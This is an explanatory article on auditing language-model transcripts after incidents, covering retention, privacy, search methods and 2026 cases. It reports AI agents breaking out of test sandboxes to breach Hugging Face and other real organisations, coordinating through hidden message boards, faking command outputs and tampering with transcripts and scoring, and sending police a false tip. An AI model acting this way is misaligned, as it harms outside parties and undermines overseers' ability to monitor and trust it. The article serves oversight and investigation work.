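# Auditing language-model logs after an incident: what stored transcripts can and cannot show

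## What an audit of model logs is asked to show

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers connect these models to other software, so that some of the text a model writes is a command (search the web, edit a file, query a database) and the result comes back to it as more text. A model that works this way over many steps, with little supervision, is called an agent. The software that runs an agent usually keeps a log of the text that passed in and out. When an agent causes harm, or nearly does, the company that built or operates it audits these logs to work out what happened, how often and why.

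Auditing model logs drew public attention in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each had to establish how their models had broken into the computers of outside organisations during security tests. Engineers had read logs after failures for decades, but an ordinary server log is a list of requests, times and error codes. A language model's log is mostly prose, including the model's own account of why it is about to do something. An investigator therefore often has a stated reason for an action and must decide how far to trust it.

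### What a transcript holds

Suppose a public library uses an agent to tidy its membership database. A librarian tells it to remove the duplicate records, adding that this is the test copy, so no real members will notice. The agent looks through the tables, then writes in its reasoning that the server's name contains the word "live" but the librarian has described a test copy, so deleting is safe. It sends a command to delete any record with the same surname and date of birth as an earlier one. The database returns only the line "412 records deleted". The next morning, nine members cannot borrow books because the server was the live one and the command deleted their records as duplicates of their twins' records.

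A transcript is the stored record of a run, from the librarian's instruction to the agent's last message. A run is one continuous attempt by one copy of the model at a task. The prompt is the instruction plus any standing text that the library's software puts in front of it. The line about the test copy is part of the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts. The delete command is a tool call, and the transcript contains both the command and its output. The harness is the software that supplies the model's prompt, tools, memory and permissions. In this example the harness held a password for the live database, and the transcript may contain no trace of it.

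Real transcripts have the same parts, repeated many times. The main transcript in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) alternates between reasoning and tool calls for nearly 1,900 actions, with no human message in between. Each run in that assessment took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, based its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on transcripts that were mostly very long, often many millions of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

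### Five questions in one request

The director of the library will ask what happened. That request covers at least five questions, and they call for different evidence:

- What did the agent write and do?
- How many times has this happened?
- What did the agent take its situation to be?
- What caused it to delete the records?
- Would the system that the library runs today do it again?

An auditor can answer most of the question about words and actions from the transcript, which contains the delete command and the database's reply in full. But the reply gives only the number of deleted records, not the names on them, so the library needs a database backup to find the nine twins. The auditor also has to trust that the transcript is complete and unaltered. Still, the transcript is strongest as evidence of words and actions, and sometimes it is the first evidence anyone has. Anthropic reported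 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that neither of the two affected organisations it had reached had noticed the intrusion before Anthropic found it in its own records.

To count cases, the auditor needs the library's other transcripts and a rule for what counts. The rule must settle, for example, whether to include a run in which the agent sent the same command and the database refused it. Published figures depend heavily on such choices. In July Anthropic counted three incidents in six runs, because four of the runs attacked the same company. It found them among 141,006 runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. That rate, about one in 23,500, is a poor estimate of how often Claude would attack a stranger's computer, because those four runs all came from one exercise in which the fictional target happened to share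 a name with a real company. The denominator also matters in the OpenAI case. METR found that about 700 agents took part in the attack. They were more than half of the roughly 1,200 agents that used a shared message board, but at most a few per cent of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched.

What the agent took its situation to be is harder. The chain of thought contains the words "test copy", and the obvious reading is that the agent believed the librarian. But it had also noticed the word "live" and passed over it. It may have been misled, or it may have been careless, or it may have written a justification for something it was going to do anyway. The same line of text fits each of these. Researchers use the word faithfulness for the degree to which a chain of thought reflects what produced the action, and nobody can establish it just by reading the chain of thought closely. Anthropic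 first explained its incidents by what Claude had written about being in a simulation, and by September it had judged that explanation too strong. ("Belief" is a convenient shorthand in these discussions for how a model's behaviour depends on the evidence in front of it. An auditor can use it without deciding whether a model has beliefs in the way a person does.)

The deletion has several possible causes: the librarian's false statement about the test copy, the password for the live database, the lack of a confirmation step, and whatever training inclined the model to press on and finish. All of them were present in the one run, so the transcript alone can't separate their effects. To do that, the auditor has to change one and rerun the model, a method called resampling. For example, the auditor could remove the false statement, restart the model from that point a hundred times and count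 how often the deletion still happens. Resampling tests what influenced the model's choice, but that choice was only part of the cause of the damage. If the password had allowed only reading, the agent could have made the same choice and all nine members would have kept their library cards.

The transcript is least useful for predicting whether the deployed system would do it again, because it covers only the system as it was during the incident. By the time the auditor reports, the library's supplier may have replaced the model, and the library will surely have changed the password and reworded the prompt. Predicting what the changed system will do requires testing it under conditions close to ordinary use. Even if it passes every test, it could still fail in an unusual case that nobody thought to try.

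Real audits mix these questions. METR's brief for the OpenAI case had seven, including which models took part, what instructions the agents had, in what order things happened, how the agents' reasoning changed over the days and whether the nature of the test contributed to the behaviour. The last of these is a causal question, unlike the one about the order of events. METR called all its answers preliminary. It left out of scope whether the filters on OpenAI's public models would have stopped the attack, though it thought they would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

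### Where the logs come from

The library's record is a production log, which is a transcript from a system in real use with metadata such as the account, the time and the model version. Developers hold at least three other kinds of log. Internal-use logs come from their own staff, who use models for programming and research, often before the public can. Evaluation logs come from tests where the developer sets a task to measure what a model can or will do. Training logs come largely from reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

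Some of the five questions are easier to answer with one kind of log than with another. In an evaluation, the developer wrote the task, knows what should have happened and can run it again. According to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026), a Japanese news report, Anthropic runs its evaluation tasks hundreds or thousands of times and looks for rare abnormal behaviour as well as ordinary performance. This makes evaluation logs useful for counting and for identifying causes. They are less useful for judging recurrence in ordinary use, because developers often switch off safeguards when testing dangerous abilities. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI described the test settings as unlike its production environments because the models lacked the usual system prompts, automatic review and safeguards against cyberattacks.

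A model changes during training, so two training transcripts from the same week may come from different checkpoints (saved versions of the weights). Training logs can also record the early history of a later failure. OpenAI traced the first notes that its agents left for one another to training runs in May 2026, two months before the attack. Only production logs record the deployed system doing its actual work, but the auditor usually cannot rebuild the customer's files, accounts and websites as they were on the day, and may have no right to read the conversation.

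The fullest published audits cover evaluation runs, so their results may not apply to customer traffic. Anthropic's later *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, is somewhat wider in scope and covers milder behaviour, such as submitting a form on a real website when the model should not have. Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact, and it withheld the organisations' names and some of the detail, partly at their request. One case became public anyway. On 18 July, during an automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, the police heard about it from Anthropic only in October and called the delay unacceptable.

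### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. The agents in the test ran on either GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public, or an internal research model that it did not intend to release. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access, but agents found a way to leave messages for one another in an internal service that supplied them with software packages, and they used flaws in the same service to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR estimated that the research model powered about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI described the agents' actions as a by-product of attempts to solve the test.

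In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, along with cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop the run. Axios, in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, counted these among several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, connected it with Hugging Face the next day, and made the incident public on 21 July.

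OpenAI investigated with help from outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, which it asked to validate key findings. It also invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. They focused on the period from 7 to 13 July. Their brief did not cover the training episodes in May, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure or OpenAI's handling of the incident. OpenAI's report and the outside researchers' report both came out on 26 August. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not set out to check its claims.

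### The Claude evaluation runs

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own records. Anthropic began on 23 July with transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations, stopped all such evaluations the same day, and had identified three incidents by the next day. On 27 July it notified Irregular, the outside company that had built the tests, and began contacting the three affected organisations. It published its account on 30 July.

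All three incidents arose in capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told Claude in the prompt that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems. An internal research model broke into a third organisation and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

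On 9 September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which dated from January 2026 and involved an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6. It was found in August among transcripts that the July search had missed, and it brought the total to four incidents in seven runs. Anthropic had also widened its review twice. Its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, describes automated checks over transcripts from recent internal evaluations of unreleased models, on cybersecurity and other subjects. After finding the January incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training, and found no further case as severe as the four. The September assessment examines the first three incidents in depth but the January one only preliminarily.

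METR is to investigate all four incidents. Its agreement with Anthropic initially runs for eight weeks and gives it access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. METR's 5 November report on Anthropic's use of AI in its own research is separate work, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Another incident, easily confused with these four, occurred in July 2026, when Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project on GitHub during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The attempt failed, and the institute and Anthropic published their review of it on 23 October, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

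## What the logs contain and what they leave out

An investigator can examine only the records that someone kept. In the reviews described above, OpenAI and Anthropic had run the tests themselves, held the transcripts and did not have to protect customers' privacy. After a failure in ordinary use, several organisations usually hold the evidence, each with its own rules on how long it keeps records and who may read them.

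### One wrong answer, two records

Suppose a pharmacy chain runs an assistant that answers customers' questions from the leaflets of the medicines it sells. A father asks how much paracetamol to give his two-year-old, and the assistant answers 7.5 ml, up to four times a day. That volume is right for the infant suspension, which contains 120 mg per 5 ml, but his bottle contains 250 mg per 5 ml, so the child gets about twice the intended dose. The father complains and sends the pharmacy a screenshot of the reply.

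With only the screenshot, the investigator can rule out very little. The father may never have mentioned the strength of his bottle. The assistant may have looked up the wrong leaflet, or the leaflet may contain a mistake. The harness may have dropped part of the conversation before the model received it. The model may have had all the information it needed and misread it. The supplier may have switched to a new version of the model that morning, or the model may usually get this right and have made a chance error. The right repair depends on which of these happened.

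Now suppose the pharmacy kept everything. The father wrote in his first message that he had "the 250 mg one". By the time he asked about the dose, eleven messages later, the harness had replaced the early messages with a summary to save space, and the summary mentions only "children's paracetamol". The search tool returned the correct leaflets for both strengths. The model's reasoning text reads "standard infant suspension, age two, so 7.5 ml". The supplier has not changed the model for three months.

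The investigator can now rule out that the father didn't mention the strength, that the leaflet was wrong, or that the new model version caused the error. But the investigator still doesn't know whether the model would have given the right dose if it had seen the strength, and would have to rerun it with the missing words restored to find out. The record of one conversation also can't show how many other customers got answers based on a poor summary. And the assumption in the reasoning text may or may not have produced the dose.

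### The records to keep

| Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Full prompt, with standing instructions, conversation and retrieved documents | What did the model have in front of it? |
| Exact checkpoint | Which version of the model wrote this, and can anyone run it again? |
| Sampling settings | Was this a typical output or a rare one? |
| Tool inputs and outputs | What did the model ask other software to do, and what came back? |
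| Reasoning text | What did the model write about its situation and its options? |
| Timestamps and identifiers | In what order did things happen, and which records belong together? |
| Harness version and the harness's own logs | What did the surrounding software add, remove or block? |
| Permissions and credentials | What could the agent have reached? |
| State of outside systems before and after | What changed in the world? |

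The full prompt is probably the most valuable item in a log. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents that involve agents, recommends saving the reasoning text but ranks the agent's input above it. One reason is that an attacker's text may exist only briefly. Someone could plant instructions on a web page, wait for an agent to read them and then restore the page. A log that held only the page's address would lead the investigator to a page that no longer contains the instructions, so the log has to hold the words the model received.

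Sampling settings are easy to overlook. At each step the model gives every candidate token a score. The software divides the scores by a number called the temperature and picks a token with probability proportional to e^(score/temperature). Suppose that when the pharmacy's assistant wrote the dose, the right amount scored 2 points higher than the wrong one and all other candidates had negligible probability. The model would write the wrong dose about 12 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, but about 2 per cent of the time at 0.5. An investigator who reruns the model at the wrong temperature could misjudge the fault's frequency by a factor of six.

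Identifiers matter most when several agents share a job. Chan and colleagues' *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), an early proposal for tracking agents, points out that investigators may have to combine the logs of different agents when one continues another's work. OpenAI's agents left messages for one another on a shared board, so no single transcript could have contained the whole attack. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) adds that the memory systems agents now use may not support this kind of tracing.

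Permissions need a record of their own, because a transcript may contain no trace of them, as with the library's database password.

### Matching records to causes

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, started from the possible causes of an incident and worked out which records would test each one. They borrowed the approach from aviation, where investigators trace an accident through a chain of causes, from a pilot's slip to the airline's management. Their chain for an AI agent has three classes of factors.

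System factors are features of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data, human feedback during training, the learning method, the standing prompt and the scaffolding (the paper's word for much of what this reference calls the harness). Contextual factors are specific to the occasion, such as how clear the task was, which tools the agent had, whether they worked, and what information it received. An attacker's hidden instructions count as contextual. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent handled the task, which the paper divides into failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and action. The paper uses "cognitive" to classify behaviour, without claiming that agents think as people do.

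The pharmacy's case includes an example of each class. The component that wrote the poor summary is a system factor, and the father's question, which left out the strength, is a contextual one. The model then assumed a strength instead of asking, which is an error of understanding. An investigator who stopped at the model's assumption would recommend a better model and leave the summariser unchanged. The classes overlap in places, and the authors advise analysts to choose the one that points to a useful correction.

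Their table of records suggests what to save first. The model's reasoning, its responses and actions, and the metadata (times, identifiers, location) are relevant to all three classes. The user's prompts, any retrieved material, and facts about the tools, such as their versions and error messages, are relevant only to contextual factors. Logs from the scaffolding's components are relevant to system factors.

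Ezell and colleagues then separate what an incident report should contain from what a company should keep in case an investigator asks for it. They do this because the most useful records are also the most private. A report should identify the exact model and system version, give harmless settings such as the temperature, describe the tools and include the activity logs with sensitive parts removed. The company should keep:

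- the complete inputs and outputs of the model and of every other component
- a log of changes for each new version of the model or scaffolding
- the agent's attempts to use each tool, how it gained access, and the tool's state before, during and after

For severe incidents, they also want investigators to have access to the same model version in the same runtime environment, on the developer's premises if necessary.

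A log of changes to the model can help investigators trace a behavior to its cause. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model and found that it had begun to flatter users. OpenAI said that several changes had each looked beneficial but might have caused the problem in combination. An outside investigator with only the transcripts would have had many examples of flattery but no way to connect them to those changes.

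The paper applies its framework to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers had shown that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Public documents showed that the scaffolding had failed to filter the email, but not whether the model had mistaken the hidden text for a request from its user or had recognised it as foreign and obeyed anyway. The case is good evidence that public advisories contain too little detail for finding causes. Neither the case nor the rest of the paper tests whether investigators who have all the recommended records identify the right cause more often.

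### How long the records last

Most of these records are deleted within weeks. The table gives the main retention terms in 2026 for businesses that send prompts to a model through an API, the interface that lets one company's software use another's. The terms come from OpenAI's developer documentation and two Anthropic pages, *How long do you store my organization's data?* and *API and data retention*.

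| Material | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts and responses | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days |
| Grounds for keeping them longer | Legal duty, or need to protect its services or others from harm | Legal duty, or a suspected breach of its usage policy (text up to 2 years, classifier scores up to 7) |
| Customers with a zero-retention agreement | Nothing after the response, with narrow exceptions | Nothing after the response, unless flagged or under a legal duty |
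| Saved conversations and hosted agent sessions | Until deletion | Until deletion |

Anthropic's policy for business customers is to delete API content within 30 days, but its developer page describes conversation content as not retained by default, except for the most capable models. An investigator who asks for a transcript on day 20 needs to know which description applies to the account, because the transcript may never have been retained.

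Thirty days is short compared with how long incidents take to surface. Anthropic found its January 2026 incident in August by searching evaluation transcripts it still had. If an API customer's agent had done the same thing on the same day, Anthropic would have deleted the transcript by early March unless something had flagged it.

The transcripts that survive longer are also a biased sample. Anthropic keeps text for two years if its classifiers flag it as breaking the company's usage policy. The father's question about paracetamol broke no policy, so the conversation would not be flagged for keeping. An auditor who searches the surviving transcripts a year later will therefore find mostly the kinds of trouble that the classifiers could already detect. After two years, only a classifier score may remain even from a flagged conversation.

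Customers can preserve some logs themselves. OpenAI keeps the compliance logs it offers large organisations for 30 days, and advises customers who want them for longer to download them continuously. Anthropic's compliance service keeps transcripts of sessions run on employees' own machines for six years by default. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer wherever agents do risky work, such as making purchases or helping with financial decisions, even before anything has gone wrong. That would help in the pharmacy's case, but it would also mean storing thousands of parents' questions about sick children.

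For consumers, retention depends on the user's choices. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, Anthropic removes a deleted chat from its back-end storage within 30 days. If the user allows training, Anthropic may keep a version without identifying details for up to five years. It also keeps feedback, such as a thumbs-down or a bug report, and the associated data for five years, which may preserve evidence that would otherwise be deleted.

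Anthropic and OpenAI have recently begun to compete over data retention. Since June 2026 Anthropic has required at least 30 days' retention for its Fable and Mythos models. It argues that some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as those that send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one works. Anthropic's *Covered Models* page describes a temporary exemption for some customers and a system, due in phases from autumn 2026, that would let customers hold the monitoring data in their own cloud storage. OpenAI has tried to keep its promise of zero retention for its most capable models. Axios reported the contrast in August in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

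### Who may read them

When Anthropic ended zero retention for its most capable models, it promised the affected customers that nobody on its staff could read their stored conversations by default. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes a small group of approved reviewers who can open a conversation through a controlled route, for example after an automated system flags it. Anthropic records every access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. These restrictions are sensible protection for customers' secrets, but they also mean that an investigator who suspects a new kind of failure can't simply read a few hundred conversations to check.

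*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an alternative called Private Safety Processing. The customer's content stays on the customer's own systems, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Automated software looks for patterns across related conversations and sends OpenAI the category and severity of any alert. The customer gets the full alert, and OpenAI's staff see the conversation only if the customer chooses to share it.

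Suppose OpenAI receives a signal that means "cyber misuse, high severity". It can count such signals and suspend an account. But from the signal alone, it can't tell whether a user asked for an attack or an agent started one on its own initiative, check for a false alarm, or review old conversations using a better definition of the problem. It depends on the customer for that, and the customer may be at fault. In its documentation, OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a particular customer where reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe harm. Staff may then read content that its classifiers flag in later conversations, but they can't recover earlier ones that OpenAI never stored.

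Aggregate statistics protect privacy by omitting individual conversations, but this also hides rare events. A monthly report on the pharmacy's assistant might show only a total of 4,000 conversations about children's medicines, including the one with the double dose. If the report also omits very small groups to prevent identification, it will tend to leave out the unusual cases an investigator most wants to see.

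Another approach is to keep the conversations but replace the names with codes. This preserves much more evidence, but it protects privacy less than it appears to. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data treated this way. Replacing names also makes it harder to match a complaint to its conversation.

### Gaps in a log that nobody deleted

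Some evidence never enters the log, most obviously reasoning text. Some providers withhold it from customers or supply only a summary, so the pharmacy's own log might contain the dose but no mention of the "standard infant suspension". A summary may also omit the half-sentence that mattered. The developer may hold the full reasoning, which is one reason Ezell and colleagues want developers to add information to reports from users and other outsiders.

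Shortened context can mislead an investigator more, because the log may look complete. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so in long conversations the harness deletes old material or replaces it with a summary, a step known as compaction. Anthropic's API, for example, can clear old tool results and old reasoning while the agent is working. Suppose the pharmacy had stored the conversation as the father saw it on his screen. The investigator would find "the 250 mg one" near the top and blame the model for ignoring it, when the harness had caused the error. To prevent this, the log needs to include the exact prompt the model received at each step. Providers may not keep a copy, so the customer's own harness has to save both the full and the shortened versions. With storage switched off, OpenAI retains nothing from compaction on its servers, and Anthropic returns the shortened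 version to the customer without storing it.

Records of an agent's effects outside the conversation may be held elsewhere. If an agent controls a computer through Anthropic's API, the screenshots and files stay with the customer. If it works in a temporary workspace on OpenAI's servers, OpenAI deletes the contents once the workspace expires. A third company that supplies a tool keeps records under its own policy. If the customer reaches the model through a cloud service such as Amazon Bedrock, the cloud provider handles the data. Users may also supply files and context that the company deploying the agent cannot monitor. An investigator may have to approach four or five organisations within the same month, before the shortest retention period runs out.

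Even then, some facts aren't in any log. Ezell and colleagues note, for example, that screenshots from an agent using a web browser may not show that the user had agreed to a data-collection policy in an earlier session. In the pharmacy's case, the father's bottle is the only record of what the child took.

### The law on keeping and changing evidence

The European Union's AI Act will make some logs compulsory. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 12*, a high-risk AI system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. High-risk uses include hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The system's supplier (*Article 19*) and the organisation that uses it (*Article 26*) must each keep the logs for at least six months, unless other law, especially on personal data, provides otherwise. Each duty covers only logs under that organisation's control,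 so a supplier that stores nothing for a customer may have little to keep.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amending law known as the AI Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to the National Law Review, stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

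A six-month retention period is a clear improvement on 30 days, but it would have ended in July for an incident in January that nobody noticed until August. The general duty in Article 12 calls for traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, and it does not list records such as reasoning text or sampling settings. A company could plausibly comply and still be unable to explain a wrong dose. Many agents, including one that tidies a library's database, may fall outside the high-risk category.

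Under the European Commission's text of *Article 73*, a supplier that reports a serious incident must investigate without delay and correct the problem. But it must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. If the pharmacy's assistant were a high-risk system, rewriting the live summariser to see whether the fault went away would probably count as such an alteration, while rerunning a saved copy would leave the system unchanged. It is therefore safer to copy the checkpoint, the prompts and the harness before anyone repairs them.

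Article 73 was not postponed with the logging duties. It starts on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a reference site for the Act. But it applies to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't start until December 2027, so it is unclear how much Article 73 covers before then.

Courts can also override a company's promise to delete. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers, who were suing OpenAI over copyright, wanted the logs as possible evidence that the model had reproduced their articles. The order covered chats that users had deleted themselves, and OpenAI objected that it conflicted with its privacy commitments. Most of the affected users were not involved in the dispute. OpenAI's obligation to preserve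 new conversations ended that September.

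## Finding the relevant transcripts and estimating what was missed

Suppose the pharmacy chain acted before its records expired and saved a month of conversations, 200,000 in all. It knows that one father got the wrong dose because the software summarised his conversation and dropped the strength of his medicine. It wants to know how many other parents got a wrong dose for the same reason. Its staff can't read every conversation, so they have to search them. If the search finds 60 cases, they still won't know how many it missed, and the total could be 65 or 600.

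To find the relevant transcripts, the investigator defines what counts as a case, decides which transcripts to search, runs a fast filter over them, reads what the filter flags, and checks a sample of what it did not flag. The last step is the easiest to skip when time is short, because nothing in the flagged transcripts shows whether the filter found every case or missed half of them.

### Defining the case and the set

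The pharmacy could count every conversation in which the summary left out a medicine's strength, only those in which the assistant then gave a wrong dose, or only those in which a child took that dose. The broadest count is the most useful for fixing the software because it includes omissions that happened to cause no harm. A regulator would probably ask first for the narrowest count, which the pharmacy can't get without phoning parents.

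METR's count of about 700 agents in the attack on Hugging Face included agents whose activity clearly served the attack, for example by looking for exposed Hugging Face passwords online. A stricter definition would have given a smaller number. METR also estimated the share of agents that showed an interest in tampering with the transcripts of their own runs. Its final search found 20 per cent or more, which METR thinks is too low because the model doing the search interpreted the question narrowly. Earlier estimates of around 50 per cent used looser criteria that included some other ways of tampering with the scoring.

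A finding of "no further cases" also depends on how a case is defined. Anthropic reported no other case as severe as the four it already knew about, but this did not rule out milder ones, such as those it described in October.

The pharmacy next has to choose which transcripts to search. The fault in its system can only occur in conversations that the harness has summarised. If the harness logs each summary, the pharmacy can use the log to find the 12,000 of its 200,000 conversations that were summarised and set the other 188,000 aside unread. This is the safest way to narrow a search, because it follows from how the fault works and needs no guess about what customers wrote. But it only works if the log is complete. If some branches still ran an older version of the harness that didn't log its summaries, the search would miss all their cases.

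### Keywords, classifiers and agents

The pharmacy might start by searching for conversations that contain both "paracetamol" and "mg". This search takes little computing power, gives the same result every time, and follows a rule anyone can read and criticise. But it misses conversations that use other words for the drug or its strength. For example, a mother who wrote "the six plus Calpol" named a brand of children's paracetamol and its strength without using either search term.

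Keyword searches work best on text with a fixed form. METR had a copy of the storage area that OpenAI's agents used as their main message board, with about 20 million entries. The agents began their messages with "zz", so searching for those two letters narrowed the entries to about 1.2 million. Searches for other patterns worked less well. For example, some agents had set traps that would send a signal when the scoring software touched their files. METR searched for the usual wording of these signals and got 351 entries, most of which it expects are false positives.

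A loose search pattern does little harm if its results are easy to check. The agents had cut many files into hundreds or thousands of pieces to post them. METR searched for the pieces with deliberately overbroad patterns, then had software try to reassemble and decode each group of matches. The software decoded 4,489 files, which confirmed that those groups were real file pieces.

A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories. In recent audits it is often a language model that reads each transcript, or each stretch of one, and answers the same question about it. A classifier can recognise "the six plus Calpol". METR ran twelve such searches over all of its roughly 1,300 transcripts. For each stretch of text, METR had GPT-5.6 Sol list the relevant entries, explain them and rate their importance from 1 to 5.

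A classifier can miss behavior that its question doesn't cover. METR's first search for deception missed that some agents had faked the recorded output of their own commands. METR came across examples while following up an earlier search, wrote a new question about tampering, and then found faked output in at least 96 transcripts.

They are also expensive. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of computing credits in six days, or roughly $300 per transcript. Those transcripts were exceptionally long, and METR analysed them in many ways, but at the same rate, the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched would cost well over $100 billion to analyse. Large searches therefore need a cheaper filter to select which transcripts to analyse this way.

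In an agentic search, a model gets a goal and some search tools and decides where to look. It might search the pharmacy's records for "overdose", find a message from a worried parent that mentions Calpol, and search for that next. This can be fast, and it can turn up kinds of cases that nobody thought to describe. But the investigator may not know which transcripts the model never opened, and a repeat search may take a different route. Agentic search is therefore good for finding leads but a poor basis for counting cases or claiming that there are no others.

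A person or a model has to read the transcripts that any filter flags. METR searched for agents that had considered warning a human about the attack and got ten hits, but only three to six proved correct on a closer reading. Readers can also wrongly reject a flag. Anthropic found that its staff had dismissed some valid warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms, which kept those environments in use for longer.

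The final step is to check what the filter left behind, as METR did in its work on the message board. METR and an OpenAI researcher examined the roughly 18.8 million entries that the filter had excluded because they did not begin with "zz". These entries did not look like messages, so the filter had worked for finding messages. But in a random sample of them, more than 90 per cent related to agents cheating on cybersecurity tasks. A search for cheating that used the same filter would have missed these entries.

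### Anthropic's two searches

Until the summer of 2026, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the tests were over. Sampling is a reasonable way to monitor common behaviour, but it usually misses rare events. If a company reviews a random 5 per cent of its runs and seven of them contain an attack on a real organisation, the review has a 70 per cent chance of missing all seven.

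The July search was Anthropic's first attempt to cover everything relevant. Anthropic relied on an agentic search because it had 141,006 runs to check and wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. The search found three incidents by the next day.

In August, Anthropic's staff were assembling transcripts to share with METR when they found another set in which Claude had been able to reach the internet. It contained the fourth incident, from January. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 disabled its own target by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. The model tried to abandon the task, but a flaw in the test prevented it. It then found a way onto the internet, broke into an outside organisation's system, gained administrator-level access and read one person's personal information.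 It stopped only when it used up its computing allowance.

This was a serious incident, and by Anthropic's account the July search missed the whole set of transcripts that contained it. That is a failure of coverage, whereas reading a transcript and misjudging it is a failure of detection. A search finds a case only if it includes the transcript and its reader recognises the case. If a search includes 80 per cent of the transcripts that contain cases, and its reader recognises 90 per cent of the cases it sees, it will find 72 per cent of all cases. A perfect reader would raise that to only 80 per cent.

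If a reader has misjudged some transcripts, the investigator can give the same transcripts to a better reader. But to find transcripts that were left out of the search, the investigator has to compare the list of transcripts searched with a list of runs that someone made for another purpose, such as the scheduling records of the computers that ran the tests. Anthropic discovered its gap in roughly this way, though by luck, because METR's investigation gave its staff a reason to collect the transcripts a second time.

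Anthropic's second search covered many more transcripts, roughly 481 million. They included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, along with many evaluations on subjects other than cybersecurity, training environments, and the logs of subagents (helper agents that another agent starts). A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, a little under 2 per cent. Claude then reviewed all of those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

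Searching for network addresses was a sensible choice because it doesn't depend on what the model wrote about its situation. In the worst of the first three incidents, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. An investigator might therefore have searched for attacks in which the model called its environment simulated. That search would have missed the January incident because, according to SecurityWeek, the model involved never described its environment that way.

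A model can reach the internet without leaving an address in its transcript. For example, it could run a ready-made program that connects to an outside server and prints only the word "done". The first scan could miss that transcript, and Claude would then never read it. The scan left about 472 million transcripts unflagged, and what we can infer about them depends on how often it would have flagged a real case.

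### How METR got a usable set of transcripts

At OpenAI, METR and Redwood started with transcripts selected for them. They received about 80 at first and about 200 more before their first visit ended. OpenAI told METR that it had assembled the combined set of about 285 by searching for signs of steps in the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web domain, Hugging Face's internal systems or the security flaws that the agents had used.

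A set of transcripts chosen this way is useful for working out how an attack proceeded. It can't show what share of agents joined in, because the transcripts were chosen for signs of joining in. For the same reason, the pharmacy couldn't use its complaints file to estimate how often the assistant gets a dose wrong.

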